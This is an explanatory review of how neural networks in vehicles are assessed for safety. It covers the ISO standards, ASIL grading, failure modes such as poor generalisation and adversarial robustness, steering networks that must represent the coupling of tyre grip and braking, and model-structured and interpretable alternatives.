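# Robustness and Reliability of Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Vehicle Control

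## What safety assurance asks of a neural network in a vehicle

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer sets by working through examples. Carmakers and their suppliers use these networks to find pedestrians in camera images, to estimate quantities that no sensor measures directly (such as road grip or the charge left in a battery), and increasingly to steer, brake and choose a path. Safety assurance means showing that these networks will not create unreasonable risk, both before the vehicle goes on sale and for as long as it is on the road.

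For ordinary vehicle software, engineers routinely write down what the software must do, other engineers check the code against that description, and a standard sets how thorough they must be. This process doesn't suit neural networks well. Nobody can write a complete description of what a pedestrian detector must do, and the finished network contains no code that a reviewer could check for mistakes.

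### Inside a trained network

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and processes it in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer outputs the answer, such as a steering angle or the probability that a pedestrian is in the frame. To train the network, engineers repeatedly feed it examples with known answers, measure the error and shift all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.

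Older image-recognition software relied on people to choose which features to look for, such as edges, colours and textures. Deep networks, which have many layers, learn such features from the data. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, a literature review and industry study from Sweden, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) count this as a major advantage. It also makes the networks hard to inspect. A state-of-the-art network at that time could have hundreds of millions of weights, and a single weight seldom represents anything an engineer would recognise.

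Automated vehicles commonly process data in four stages: sensing, perception, planning and control. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) assume this arrangement in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. Perception turns raw camera or radar data into a list of objects, planning chooses a path around them, and control converts the path into steering and braking commands. Neural networks are most common in perception. Others work alongside these stages as estimators, and some control the vehicle themselves in a closed loop, where each command moves the vehicle and so changes the next input. An end-to-end network replaces most of the stages and maps sensor data to a driving action or path.

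### Capacity, robustness, reliability

Capacity is the range of input-output relations a model can represent. It depends on the model's size, structure, inputs and memory. For example, a network without memory that receives one still image at a time cannot determine how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing, however many weights it has.

Robustness means that the output stays acceptable when something disturbs the input. The participants in the Swedish workshops that Borg and colleagues ran tended to translate the word as "something you can trust", which is hard to test. The mathematical version is sharper. Write f for the network, x for an input and ‖ ‖ for a measure of distance. The network is robust at x if

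for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ e, it holds that ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ d.

For any input within distance e of x, the output differs from the output at x by at most d. An engineer might set e to a slight change in the brightness of each pixel and d to one degree of steering angle.

A robustness requirement must hold for every input in a set, and random testing can easily miss the worst one. Suppose a network were just a weighted sum of a million pixels, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.001, and each pixel could shift by up to 0.01. Random shifts mostly cancel, so the output typically moves by about 0.01. If every pixel instead shifts by the full amount in the direction that raises the output, the output moves by 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10, a thousand times as far. A tester who adds random noise to images would almost never find that case. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the arithmetic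 shows why passing a test on a thousand noisy images is weak evidence about all possible ones, and why some engineers use formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in the set.

The condition has two gaps. It applies only around one input x, so it implies nothing about an image taken on another street. It also does not require f(x) to be correct. A function that returns the same steering angle for every image satisfies the condition with d = 0. A model with very little capacity can easily be robust in this sense, so a robustness result means little unless we also know whether the model can do the task.

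Reliability is how often the function performs correctly over a stated period and range of conditions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), written at the chipmaker Qualcomm, gives example robustness and reliability requirements for a network that checks whether a car is on a road where the driver may let go of the wheel. For robustness, the network must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres. For reliability, it must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false result in ten hours of continuous operation.

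Those two reliability figures differ widely. The network must update its confidence score at least five times a second, which makes 180,000 updates in ten hours. If each update counts as a classification, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in that time, while the other clause allows one. The percentage therefore constrains the network very little, although it sounds demanding. A reliability requirement needs a period, a set of conditions and a rule for what counts as one failure.

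### Three ISO documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the subject in three documents. ISO 26262, on functional safety, deals with faults such as a programming mistake, a broken wire or a memory chip that flips a bit. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), deals with harm that arises even though nothing is broken. For example, a camera and its software may work exactly as designed and still miss an obstacle in a certain light. The performance limit is called an insufficiency, and the light is the triggering condition that turns it into hazardous behaviour. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by drivers.

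Trained networks can go wrong in both ways, and the third document covers them specifically. ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a form it can issue sooner than a full International Standard. The document extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI elements and ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. It also covers some functions that ISO 21448 leaves out. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, but ISO 21448 does not, because it applies only where safety depends on a correct picture of the surroundings.

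ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. Engineers do that analysis under the two older documents, then assign the resulting safety requirements to the AI element.

### Five ways a network falls short

A neural network can create hazards even when it has no fault in the ordinary sense. Pavlitska and colleagues take a list of five limitations from earlier work by Sämann and colleagues and link each to a hazard.

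| Limitation | Meaning | Example of a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Performance drops on data unlike the training data, such as rare scenes | The network misses an object in unfamiliar conditions and the car hits it |
| Efficiency | The network needs more computing power than a vehicle can easily spare | The result arrives too late to brake or steer |
| Explainability | People cannot follow how the network arrives at its output | A failure mode escapes the developers and shows up on the road |
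| Plausibility | The network gives high confidence to physically absurd outputs, such as a pedestrian in mid-air | A false obstacle sets off a wrong manoeuvre |
| Robustness | Small disturbances change the output, including ones that an attacker designs | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network report an empty road |

Some of these limitations come from biased data, poor labels or too little training, and better data can help with them. Others come from the architecture. The weighted sum above, for example, is weak because it has a great many inputs, which careful labelling would not change. Reducing one limitation can also worsen another. Pruning, which removes weights to make a network faster, typically reduces accuracy or robustness.

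Lack of explainability differs from the other four limitations because it causes harm indirectly, by making them harder for engineers to find. Pavlitska and colleagues still include it in their hazard table, which is defensible as record-keeping but makes its severity hard to rate. They also compared nine standards, reports and laws against the list of limitations. ISO 26262 covers none of the five. Only ANSI/UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products from Underwriters Laboratories, touches on all of them.

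### Working out an ASIL

ISO 26262 grades hazards so that engineers spend the most effort on the worst. The grade is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, and runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A get the label QM, for quality management, meaning that a company's normal quality procedures are enough. Three ratings go into the grade:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive.
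- Exposure runs from E1, a situation with very low probability, to E4, one with high probability.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

The standard sets out the grades in a table, which Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce. When all three ratings are 1 or above, their sum determines the grade. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

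Suppose the late result from the list of limitations involves a pedestrian ahead on a city street. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, has simple rating rules that give S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved and E4 for urban roads. For controllability, Pavlitska and colleagues rate late perception C3, because the driver has no time to take over. The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the hazard is ASIL D. If the network instead reports a false obstacle on the same street, with the same pedestrian at risk, the severity and exposure ratings stay the same. Pavlitska and colleagues rate implausible outputs like this one C2, because the driver can possibly regain control, so the sum is 9 and the hazard is ASIL C.

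The difference between ASIL D and ASIL C matters in practice. For handling errors in the software architecture, the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 highly recommended only graceful degradation at ASIL C, while ASIL D also called for independent parallel redundancy. Yet the controllability rating that separates the two levels here is a matter of opinion, and two groups working in the same year differ by one grade on how the absence of a driver affects it. The *SAFARI* rules give C2 to a vehicle with no driver on board, while Pavlitska and colleagues give C3 to adversarial inputs because highly automated vehicles have no driver to fall back on. Since the *SAFARI* rules never go above C2, they can never produce an ASIL D. They are a rough baseline, and Pavlitska and colleagues describe their own ratings as subjective judgements made without incident data.

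The *SAFARI* rules lower the exposure rating by one step in bad weather or poor visibility because those conditions are rarer. This reduces the late-braking hazard from ASIL D to ASIL C. But a network is also most likely to fail in unusual weather, and the rating doesn't account for that likelihood, since ISO 26262 grades the situation and what the failure would do there. This is reasonable enough for a broken wire, because a wire is no more likely to break in the situations where a break would do the most harm.

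A low grade can also hide a hazard. In the Qualcomm example, the car mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The ratings are S2, E2 and C2, which sum to 6 and give QM, and the ISO 26262 analysis also holds the driver responsible for using the function in the right place. Under ISO 21448, the same S2 and C2 ratings require a further assessment of the remaining risk because both are above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore argue that developers should not exempt a network from safety analysis because it is rated QM. Their argument is sound, because the driver cannot be relied on to notice the mistake when the car has just offered to take over the steering.

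### Why the older practice fits badly

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), written before either of the newer documents existed, examined which parts of the standard would still apply to machine learning. ISO 26262 follows the V-model, in which engineers refine requirements step by step down to code on the left side of the V and test each level against its requirements on the right. The whole process assumes a full specification of what each component must do.

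A trained network has a training set in place of the specification it should have. The training set is finite and therefore incomplete, and it may under-represent dangerous situations because they are rare. A complete specification of a pedestrian is hard to write because people recognise pedestrians from examples, and any rule they write down leaves cases out. Salay and colleagues suggest using partial rules instead, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. Such a rule can reject some false detections, but it doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian.

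A trained network also lacks the code that many software safety techniques are designed to check. When Salay and colleagues assessed ISO 26262, it listed 75 software development techniques, 34 of them for individual software units. They found that about 40% of the unit-level techniques did not apply to a trained network. For example, a ban on using one variable name for several purposes is meaningless for a network with no variable names. Techniques that ignore the inside of a component, such as testing at the boundary values of its inputs, carried over unchanged. So did fault injection, in which the tester breaks links or alters weights at random. But the highly recommended techniques that carried over were mostly for the lower ASILs, leaving the fewest for the functions with the strictest safety requirements.

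Behaviour that depends on data also causes problems after testing. Training again on the same data may produce a network that behaves much like the first but has a quite different internal structure, so an engineer cannot simply apply findings about one version to the next. Salay and colleagues also noted that greater expressive power, or capacity, usually reduces transparency. They recommended against end-to-end networks in vehicles because ISO 26262 relies on a stable division into components, which an end-to-end network lacks.

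For the Swedish study, Borg and colleagues held six workshops with companies that included makers of cars and trucks, and surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical fields, 20 of them automotive. Respondents rated robustness the most important challenge, with 29 calling it extremely important. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared. It was a convenience sample, recruited partly through LinkedIn groups, and nobody in it claimed to be a machine-learning expert, so the figures deserve little weight. The questions from the workshops remain more useful. Is a network one software unit or something larger? May engineers treat a misclassification like a random hardware failure, with a target rate? What does complete test coverage mean for a network? Which measure of accuracy belongs in a requirement?

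### The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800 organises the work as a cycle that teams repeat until the remaining risk is acceptable. The road-checking network from the Qualcomm paper illustrates most of this cycle.

The team developing the network starts with the safety requirements from the vehicle-level analysis, defines the range of inputs the network will meet, and turns both into measurable properties. In the example, the vehicle-level requirement is that the car must use several kinds of sensor to confirm that it is within its operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions for which the function exists. Abbaspour and colleagues derive from this the robustness and reliability figures above, along with a limit of 2% on differences in accuracy between urban, suburban and rural areas and between dry and wet roads. If the network's confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert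 the driver and begin a controlled slowdown within a tenth of a second. The car must also slow to 10 km/h or less if its position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds. They offer these requirements as a proof of concept. Derived requirements need a safety analysis too, because slowing to 10 km/h in motorway traffic would itself be a hazard.

The next step is to choose the technology and architecture, including the type and size of the model and the components around it. ISO's August 2024 draft lists measures such as redundant components, handling of out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data), training for robustness, estimates of the network's uncertainty, and distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Developers also decide at this stage whether to add a monitor, a simpler component that can block the network's output, and how much capacity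 the network needs. Choosing too little capacity is a serious mistake because later testing cannot fix a model that is unable to represent a relation it needs.

Data has its own lifecycle of requirements, design, collection, verification, validation and maintenance. Each safety requirement must be traceable to a requirement on the data, and vice versa. For example, if accuracy must not differ between dry and wet roads, the dataset needs enough examples of wet roads in every type of area, and someone has to define how many are enough. Participants in the Swedish workshops faced this kind of problem when they asked whether images from a car's camera could train a network for a truck, whose camera sits much higher.

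Verification then checks the network against its requirements, first alone and then together with the software that prepares its input and processes its output, in simulation and on physical vehicles. Validation checks whether the requirements were good enough once the AI system is part of the larger system. A network can pass verification and still fail validation, as the example shows. Abbaspour and colleagues mention a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. The reliability requirement in the example allows one false classification in ten hours, which at 100 km/h is one per thousand kilometres. A network that only just met this requirement would miss the target unless the driver, the other sensors or luck kept 999 out of every 1,000 false classifications from causing an undesired event. If the measured risk is too high, the team tightens the requirements, for instance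 by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and repeats the process.

Alongside testing, engineers use safety analysis to look for the causes of unsafe behaviour. They can work backwards from a collision through a tree of possible contributing errors, or examine each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. They use the findings to revise the requirements, the data and the design.

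After the sale, the manufacturer has to monitor the network in use, collect field data and review the safety argument at intervals, because roads change and detectors are trained only on past traffic. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the new version must also pass validation and approval before it goes into vehicles.

### What is settled and what is not

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses some of the older questions in three annexes, which cover identifying software units within a network, the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and performance metrics. All three are informative, ISO's term for guidance that isn't binding. The treatment of data is the larger advance. There is now a procedure for specifying and checking the training set, which in 2017 fit the V-model poorly.

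The specification sets no threshold for acceptable performance. ISO states that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The specification instead offers principles for building a safety argument for each project. It also leaves out the details of particular methods, and ISO names deep neural networks as an example. This is a large omission for a reader who wants to know whether a given network is safe, but probably an honest one, since little evidence would have supported a number in the standard.

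ISO decided on 10 February 2026 to revise the specification and received a proposal for a multi-part successor on 3 March (ISO, 2026). Two parts entered the work programme on 7 October, both planned as full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain the safety lifecycle and general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts will refine for specific methods such as machine learning. Both are at an early stage, so the 2024 specification is still in use as of December 2026.

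### The safety case

All this work ends in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. ISO/PAS 8800 uses the term assurance argument. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, the evidence is what the engineers have measured or proved, and the argument connects them. A very small invented case for the road-checking network could read:

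- Claim: on the motorways where hands-off driving is available, the network misclassifies the road at most once in ten hours of driving.
- Argument: the test drives are a fair sample of driving on those motorways, so the error rate in the tests carries over to customers.
- Evidence: in 30 hours of test drives the network made no error.

If errors came at random, at an average rate of one in ten hours, the chance of seeing none in 30 hours would be e⁻³, or about 5%, so an error-free run of that length supports the claim with roughly 95% confidence. By the same reasoning, a claim of one event per million kilometres requires three million kilometres without an event. Retraining the network restarts the count unless the team can show that the old results still apply. Real safety cases therefore also use other evidence, such as analyses, proofs and monitors.

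The statistics in this small case are strong, but its assumption of a fair sample is weak. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, distinguishes three sources of uncertainty in an assurance argument: the assumed context, the evidence, and the inference linking them. Thirty hours of driving in a dry June would be flawless evidence but a poor basis for conclusions about November. Methods exist for scoring confidence in each part and combining the scores, but the scores depend on human judgement.

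There is also a gap between the function people intend and the one they specify. The claim above covers only the number of errors, but the engineers intend that no driver lets go of the wheel on a road with oncoming traffic. A network that makes one error every eleven hours, always at the same dangerous junction, satisfies the claim but not the engineers' intention.

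## Steering networks and the relations they must represent

Networks that control a vehicle's motion typically take in its speed and the path it should follow, and output a steering angle, a torque for the wheels, or both. To be accurate, such a network has to represent how the car will respond, which depends on several interacting quantities. A model that cannot represent these interactions will consistently make errors in the same situations, however long it trains.

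### Braking and cornering share the same grip

A tyre can push against the road only up to a limit, roughly the road's friction coefficient times the load on the tyre. Braking and cornering both draw on that limit. If G is the grip limit and B is the braking force, the largest side force S still available for cornering is

S = √(G² − B²).

Here are the results for three roads, with forces for the whole car in kilonewtons (kN).

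| Grip limit | Side force without braking | Side force with 6.4 kN of braking | Cost of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |

A simple model might add separate effects for road grip G and braking B to predict side force, S = g(G) + h(B), where training can give g and h any shape. In this model, 6.4 kN of braking reduces side force by the same amount on every road, but the actual reduction is 2.3 kN on a road with a 10 kN limit and 3.2 kN on one with an 8 kN limit. At best, the model's predictions for the four side forces, with and without braking on each road, are each off by about 0.22 kN, and more measurements would not reduce this error.

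An error of 0.22 kN may be tolerable. But if most of the hard braking in the training data took place on the grippiest road, the model's estimate of the side force lost to braking will settle near 2.3 kN. On the slipperiest road it will then predict 6.4 − 2.3 = 4.1 kN of remaining side force when there is none. A controller that relied on this prediction would brake hard and turn the wheels into the bend, and the car would slide straight on.

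Some working systems leave out how tyre forces affect each other. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), a method for keeping ground vehicles inside a virtual boundary, uses the standard approximation that a tyre's side force does not depend on the braking or driving force. The paper defends such simple models for low to moderate cornering and acknowledges that more detailed ones work better near the limit of grip. The approximation is reasonable for ordinary driving, but it omits an interaction that matters when people brake and swerve together, which they do mostly in emergencies.

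Under ISO 21448, the missing interaction is an insufficiency, and hard braking in a slippery bend is its triggering condition. Ordinary driving seldom combines hard braking with a slippery bend, so a model can have a very low average test error and still fail in the manoeuvre that avoids a collision. A robustness requirement might even count against a correct model, because a correct model has to respond strongly to some small changes in its input. With 8 kN of grip, for example, raising the braking force from 7.9 to 8.0 kN removes the last 1.26 kN of side force.

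### Why a model misses a relation

Three possible causes need different remedies: the model class is too small, the input lacks the information, or the training data lack the relation.

Like the additive tyre model, a controller that drove real race cars had too small a model class. *Benchmarking Empirical and Learning-Based Approaches for Feedforward Steering Control in Autonomous Racing* (Jank, Piccinini and colleagues, 2026) examined the steering software of the Technical University of Munich's racing team. Part of the software computes a steering angle in advance from the planned path, and a feedback controller corrects the remaining error. The advance calculation adds the same amount of extra steering per unit of sideways acceleration at every speed. In simulation, it overestimated the angle by about 30% in a bend taken at 55 m/s and underestimated it by about 25% in one taken at 20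 m/s. Raising the constant would therefore reduce the error in the slow bend but increase it in the fast one. Replacing the constant with a four-parameter formula that also depends on speed cut the mean absolute error by a third.

A larger network cannot make up for missing information. A network that receives only speed and braking force cannot distinguish the 8 kN road from the 10 kN road, so the best it can do is predict something in between. Cars do not normally have a sensor for grip. In *Estimation of Tire-Road Friction for Road Vehicles*, Ribeiro and Moutinho (2019) used a time-delay network, which receives recent values of its inputs as well as current ones, to infer the friction coefficient at each wheel from the side force on the tyre in simulation. The method has little information to use on a straight road, where there is little side force.

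The clearest recent example of the effect of missing data is a controller that is not a neural network. In *Physics-Informed Direct Data-Driven Gain-Scheduled Control for Improving the Extrapolation Performance*, Yahagi, Koyanagi and colleagues (2026) tuned a steering controller on simulated driving at up to 30 km/h. The controller multiplies the error in the car's rate of turn by one gain and the accumulated error by another. Each gain is a cubic function of speed, so there are eight adjustable numbers in all. Up to 30 km/h, the car followed its target closely. Between 30 and 80 km/h, one gain turned negative, so its part of the controller steered the wrong way, while the other gain grew large, and the car strayed far from the target.

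Yahagi and colleagues then retuned the same eight numbers, using a simple physical model of the car to cover the speeds missing from the data. The mean squared error over the whole speed range fell from 0.127 to about 0.000001. With measurement noise, the improvement was smaller but still about 2,000-fold. Since the controller's form and inputs had not changed, the original failure must have come from the data.

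Comparing the error on training data with the error on new data goes some way towards separating the causes.

| Cause | Training error | Error on new data | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model class too small | High | High | A larger or differently structured model |
| Input lacks the information | High, unless the network memorises its examples | High | Another sensor or a longer history |
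| Data lack the relation | Low | Low in familiar conditions, high in the missing ones | Data or physical knowledge for those conditions |

High training error can also mean that training stalled at a poor solution. Repeating it from several random starting points is a simple way to check for this. Missing data is the hardest cause to notice because test drives usually resemble the training drives. For example, the controller tuned below 30 km/h would have passed any test in that speed range.

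In *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) explain that a network that learns by imitating a driver trains outside the closed loop, so its own commands don't affect the situations it encounters. On the road, a small error then takes the car somewhere the expert never went, and the network has no example of how to get back. ALVINN, a 1989 road-following network with a single hidden layer of four units, already had this problem. Its developer, Dean Pomerleau, addressed it by shifting and rotating the camera images so that the car appeared to be elsewhere on the road.

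### Two early experiments

In *Coupled Longitudinal and Lateral Control of a Vehicle using Deep Learning*, Devineau, Altché and colleagues (2018) tried to capture the interaction between braking and steering when most controllers handled the two separately. Their simulated car had a tyre model that included the grip limit shared by braking and steering. They generated 43,241 short drives, each with a random starting speed between 5 and 40 m/s and a random steering angle and wheel torque held constant for three seconds. They then trained two networks to work out the steering and torque from the starting state and the resulting path. One network had five fully connected layers, and the other first passed the path through convolutional layers, which pick up local patterns along it.

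The test track had a target speed of 10 m/s and a bend of 10 m radius, where a simple formula gives a maximum speed of 7.0 m/s. Two conventional controllers with separate steering and speed control went far off the path in the bend. Both networks slowed the car below the target speed and got it round. Devineau and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which gave 99% of the weight to steering errors and 1% to torque errors. The convolutional network had a root-mean-square path error of 0.43 m and a maximum error of 1.7 m, compared with 0.61 m and 3.26 m for the fully connected network.

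These are large errors for a public road. The fully connected network's torque commands also jumped between 1,000 and −1,000 newton metres in one bend, although the driving torque in its training data never exceeded 750 newton metres. Devineau and colleagues varied speed, torque and steering but kept road friction constant, and they did not include friction among the inputs. The networks could therefore learn at most how braking affects steering on one road surface, and could not represent how that effect changes with friction. Devineau and colleagues warned against using such a network on its own because they could not guarantee its stability.

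Three years later, Costa Vianna, Goubault and Putot (2021), in *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control for an Autonomous Vehicle*, looked for the smallest network that could imitate a predictive controller. At each step, this controller predicts where the car would go over the next 20 steps and searches for the steering commands that keep it closest to the path. Each search took 6.75 milliseconds on their computer. They trained networks on the controller's commands along simple paths, then let them steer a simulated car for two laps of a race track outside the training data.

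Networks that received the positions of the upcoming path points, 40 numbers in all, followed the predictive controller much more closely than networks that received only the nearest point and the direction of the path. Three hidden layers of ten units did about as well as one hidden layer of 80, with 641 parameters instead of 3,361. Either network took about 6 microseconds to run, a thousandth of the time the search took.

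Variety in the training data had an even clearer effect. The three-layer network strayed from the predictive controller's path by up to 4.6 cm after training on straight lines alone, 1.3 cm once the examples included wavy paths, and 0.39 cm once they also included spirals, with the number of examples held constant. Replacing the nonlinear function in the hidden units reduced the maximum deviation to 0.17 cm.

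These figures are impressive for imitation, but the simulation did not model tyres. The car moved at a constant 3 m/s, and the steering angle changed its heading directly, with no limit on side force. Neither the inputs nor the predictive controller's decisions included anything about braking or grip, so a network can match this controller to within two millimetres and still be useless on a wet road.

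### Why a larger network is not enough

If a model misses a relation because it is too small to represent it, a larger model can help. But larger models generally need more data, because they can also fit chance patterns in a small dataset. Costa Vianna and colleagues found that networks with two or three hidden layers did better than those with one when each layer had few units, but lost that advantage as the layers grew wider. They suspected overfitting.

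Flexibility also makes a model less reliable outside its training data, where no data constrain its output. Yahagi and colleagues tuned cubic gains that fitted the data below 30 km/h but changed sharply above that speed. A constant gain would have fitted less well, but it could not have changed sign at higher speeds.

Larger networks take longer to run and are harder to verify. Costa Vianna and colleagues also trained a network by trial and error, which needed hidden layers of 400 and 300 units for acceptable precision. It took 0.11 milliseconds per step, about 18 times as long as the small imitators, and followed the predictive controller less closely. The researchers wanted small networks partly because larger ones take more computation to verify formally, and extra layers tend to make the faster verification methods overcautious. Engineers sometimes shrink a network to make a proof feasible,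 but this can remove a relation needed to control the vehicle. Designers may also limit capacity so that people can follow a model's decisions, as in a road-surface classifier that works from a single prototype.

### Building vehicle physics into the network

Another option is to design the network so that it can produce only physically plausible behaviour. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) surveys such methods and distinguishes those that put the physics in the inputs and data, in the training objective, or in the architecture. Physics in the training objective, as in the repaired steering controller, acts only during training and discourages implausible behaviour without excluding it. Physics in the architecture constrains the network whenever it runs.

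A model-structured network follows this approach: its layers mirror the terms of a vehicle equation. Piccinini, Mungiello and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Structured Neural Networks to Control the Steering Dynamics of Autonomous Race Cars*, built one that receives the planned speed and the planned forward and sideways accelerations for the next half-second or so. It computes the steering angle as follows:

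1. It starts from the angle that would be enough if the tyres did not slip, aL/v², where a is the sideways acceleration, L the distance between the axles and v the speed.
2. It adds a correction for tyre slip from a set of local formulas. These cover five ranges of sideways acceleration and three of forward acceleration or braking.
3. It combines the results for ten moments, 0.05 seconds apart, using learned weights that account for the car's delayed response.

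The local formulas come from the physics of a four-wheeled car, and some of their terms multiply sideways acceleration by forward acceleration. The effect of braking can therefore depend on how hard the car is cornering, an interaction the additive tyre model lacks. Some coefficients also vary with speed. The whole network has 160 adjustable constants.

The data came from two laps of the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi in 2024. The first lap was for training, and the second, which was faster and on different tyres, was for validation. The comparison included the controller of the team that won that year's race, a general-purpose network with nearly the same number of constants, and an earlier model-structured network without the dependence on speed. The table gives root-mean-square errors in degrees of steering angle after training on all three sectors of the lap or on only one.

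| Steering model | Training error, three sectors | Validation error, three sectors | Validation error, one sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team's controller | 0.280 | 0.259 | – |
| General-purpose network | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.327 |
| Earlier model-structured network | 0.097 | 0.109 | 0.115 |
| New model-structured network | 0.079 | 0.103 | 0.097 |

The general-purpose network's validation error was twice that of the model-structured network, even though the two had the same inputs and about the same number of constants. Its training error was also high, which suggests that its structure was a poor match for the task. Poor random starting points may have contributed, since its error varied widely across ten of them while the model-structured network's error hardly changed. With one sector of data, the general-purpose network's training error fell to 0.132 degrees but its validation error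 rose to 0.327 degrees, the usual sign of too little data for so flexible a model.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The study also used the validation lap to help choose the network's settings and decide when to stop training, so no lap remained for an independent test. The errors are differences from recorded steering angles, and the network never steered the car.

### From prediction to driving

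Two papers from May 2026 report closed-loop tests of model-structured networks, with different results. Jank and colleagues used a detailed simulation of the full-size race car. On a recorded lap, the model-structured network's root-mean-square error was 39% lower than that of the team's controller, and a general-purpose network with memory did slightly better. The four-parameter formula's error was only 17% lower than the controller's.

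The order reversed when the car was driven. Its best lap took 57.7 seconds with the four-parameter formula, 57.9 with the team's controller and 58.2 with either network. The formula also allowed the highest acceleration limits before the car strayed more than 2.2 m from its path, and the model-structured network allowed the lowest. Retraining both networks on their own driving cut their lap times by 0.15 seconds, but they remained slower than the formula.

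Jank and colleagues traced this to a helpful error in the two simple methods, which overestimate the steering angle while the car brakes into a bend. The car therefore turns in early, cuts the corner and has room to drift outwards. The networks predict the angle more accurately and turn in later, following a path from a planner that uses a simplified model of the car. A safety case therefore cannot substitute low prediction error on recorded drives for closed-loop tests. The winning method is also harder to defend than its lap time suggests, because a better planner might remove the benefit of the error.

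In *Trajectory Planning and Control near the Limits*, Piccinini, Zambiasi and colleagues (2026) had more success with a real one-tenth-scale car. Their network had six coefficients for the car's handling and ten weights for its timing, and it trained on about 18 seconds of driving. Adding it to a geometric controller that ignores tyre slip reduced the mean path error from 5.1 to 4.0 cm and made the steering much smoother. That controller was an easier baseline to beat than the race team's tuned controller, and an external camera system supplied the car's position. The network was small enough to interpret. Its largest timing weight was on the plan 0.2 seconds ahead, which reflects the delay in the car's steering response.

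When the planned path required more acceleration, the car hit the track boundary. It completed the lap only after a separate module began recalculating its speed as it drove. A steering network cannot control speed, and no steering angle can produce more side force than the tyres can generate.

Even this tiny network took 2.3 milliseconds to run on average and 5.5 milliseconds at worst, with 6.7 milliseconds available in each control cycle. The 2021 imitator, which has 641 constants, took about 6 microseconds on a laptop-class processor, so the number of constants is a poor guide to computing time across different hardware and software.

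### What built-in physics rules out

According to the survey by Piccinini and colleagues, stronger physical assumptions can improve a model's generalisation but limit its ability to represent behaviour that departs from them. For example, the earlier version of the race-car network could not represent how the car's handling changes with speed, however much data it was trained on. Someone had to notice the effect in the measurements and add a term for it.

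The physical model that fixed the steering controller at speeds above 30 km/h has a similar gap. It assumes that side force grows in proportion to tyre slip, with no upper limit. This is reasonable for gentle turns at 80 km/h but wrong in an emergency swerve, where the model would not capture the loss of grip. The newer race-car network allows for nonlinear tyres, but its inputs do not include road friction, so it would output the same steering angle for a given plan on a wet track as on a dry one.

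Some networks in the survey estimate the parameters of a vehicle model and confine them to physically sensible ranges. This excludes absurd values, but limits chosen for dry roads could also exclude the correct value on ice. Residual learning is less restrictive. Engineers keep a physical model and train a network to predict only its errors, so the network can represent effects that the equations omit. However, its corrections may be erratic outside the training data unless they are bounded.

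Model-structured networks take considerable expertise to design, and their performance depends heavily on which physical principles the designer includes. Their explicit assumptions are an advantage for safety assurance, because a reviewer who knows about tyres can check for a term that links braking, cornering and grip, and object if it is missing.

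## A road-surface classifier chosen because it could be explained

A tyre sounds different on a wet road than on a dry one. Engineers at Porsche and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems used this difference in a component called Tyre Noise Recognition. Microphones in the wheel housings record the noise, and a classifier determines in real time whether the road is dry, meaning nothing lies between the tyre and the surface. The chassis and powertrain controls then adapt, for instance by adjusting the suspension or spoiler. Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues describe the safety case they built for the component in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (2021).

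The classifier learns from data and compares each sound with a stored pattern for a dry road. Engineers can inspect that pattern and judge whether it makes sense. *An Overview of the Research on Texture Based Plant Leaf Classification* (2013) counts this family of methods as a special case of neural networks, but the classifier is not a neural network in the sense used so far, and it lacks the stacked layers that make deep networks hard to follow. Burton and colleagues treat the choice of such a simple model as part of the safety argument and contrast it with neural networks.

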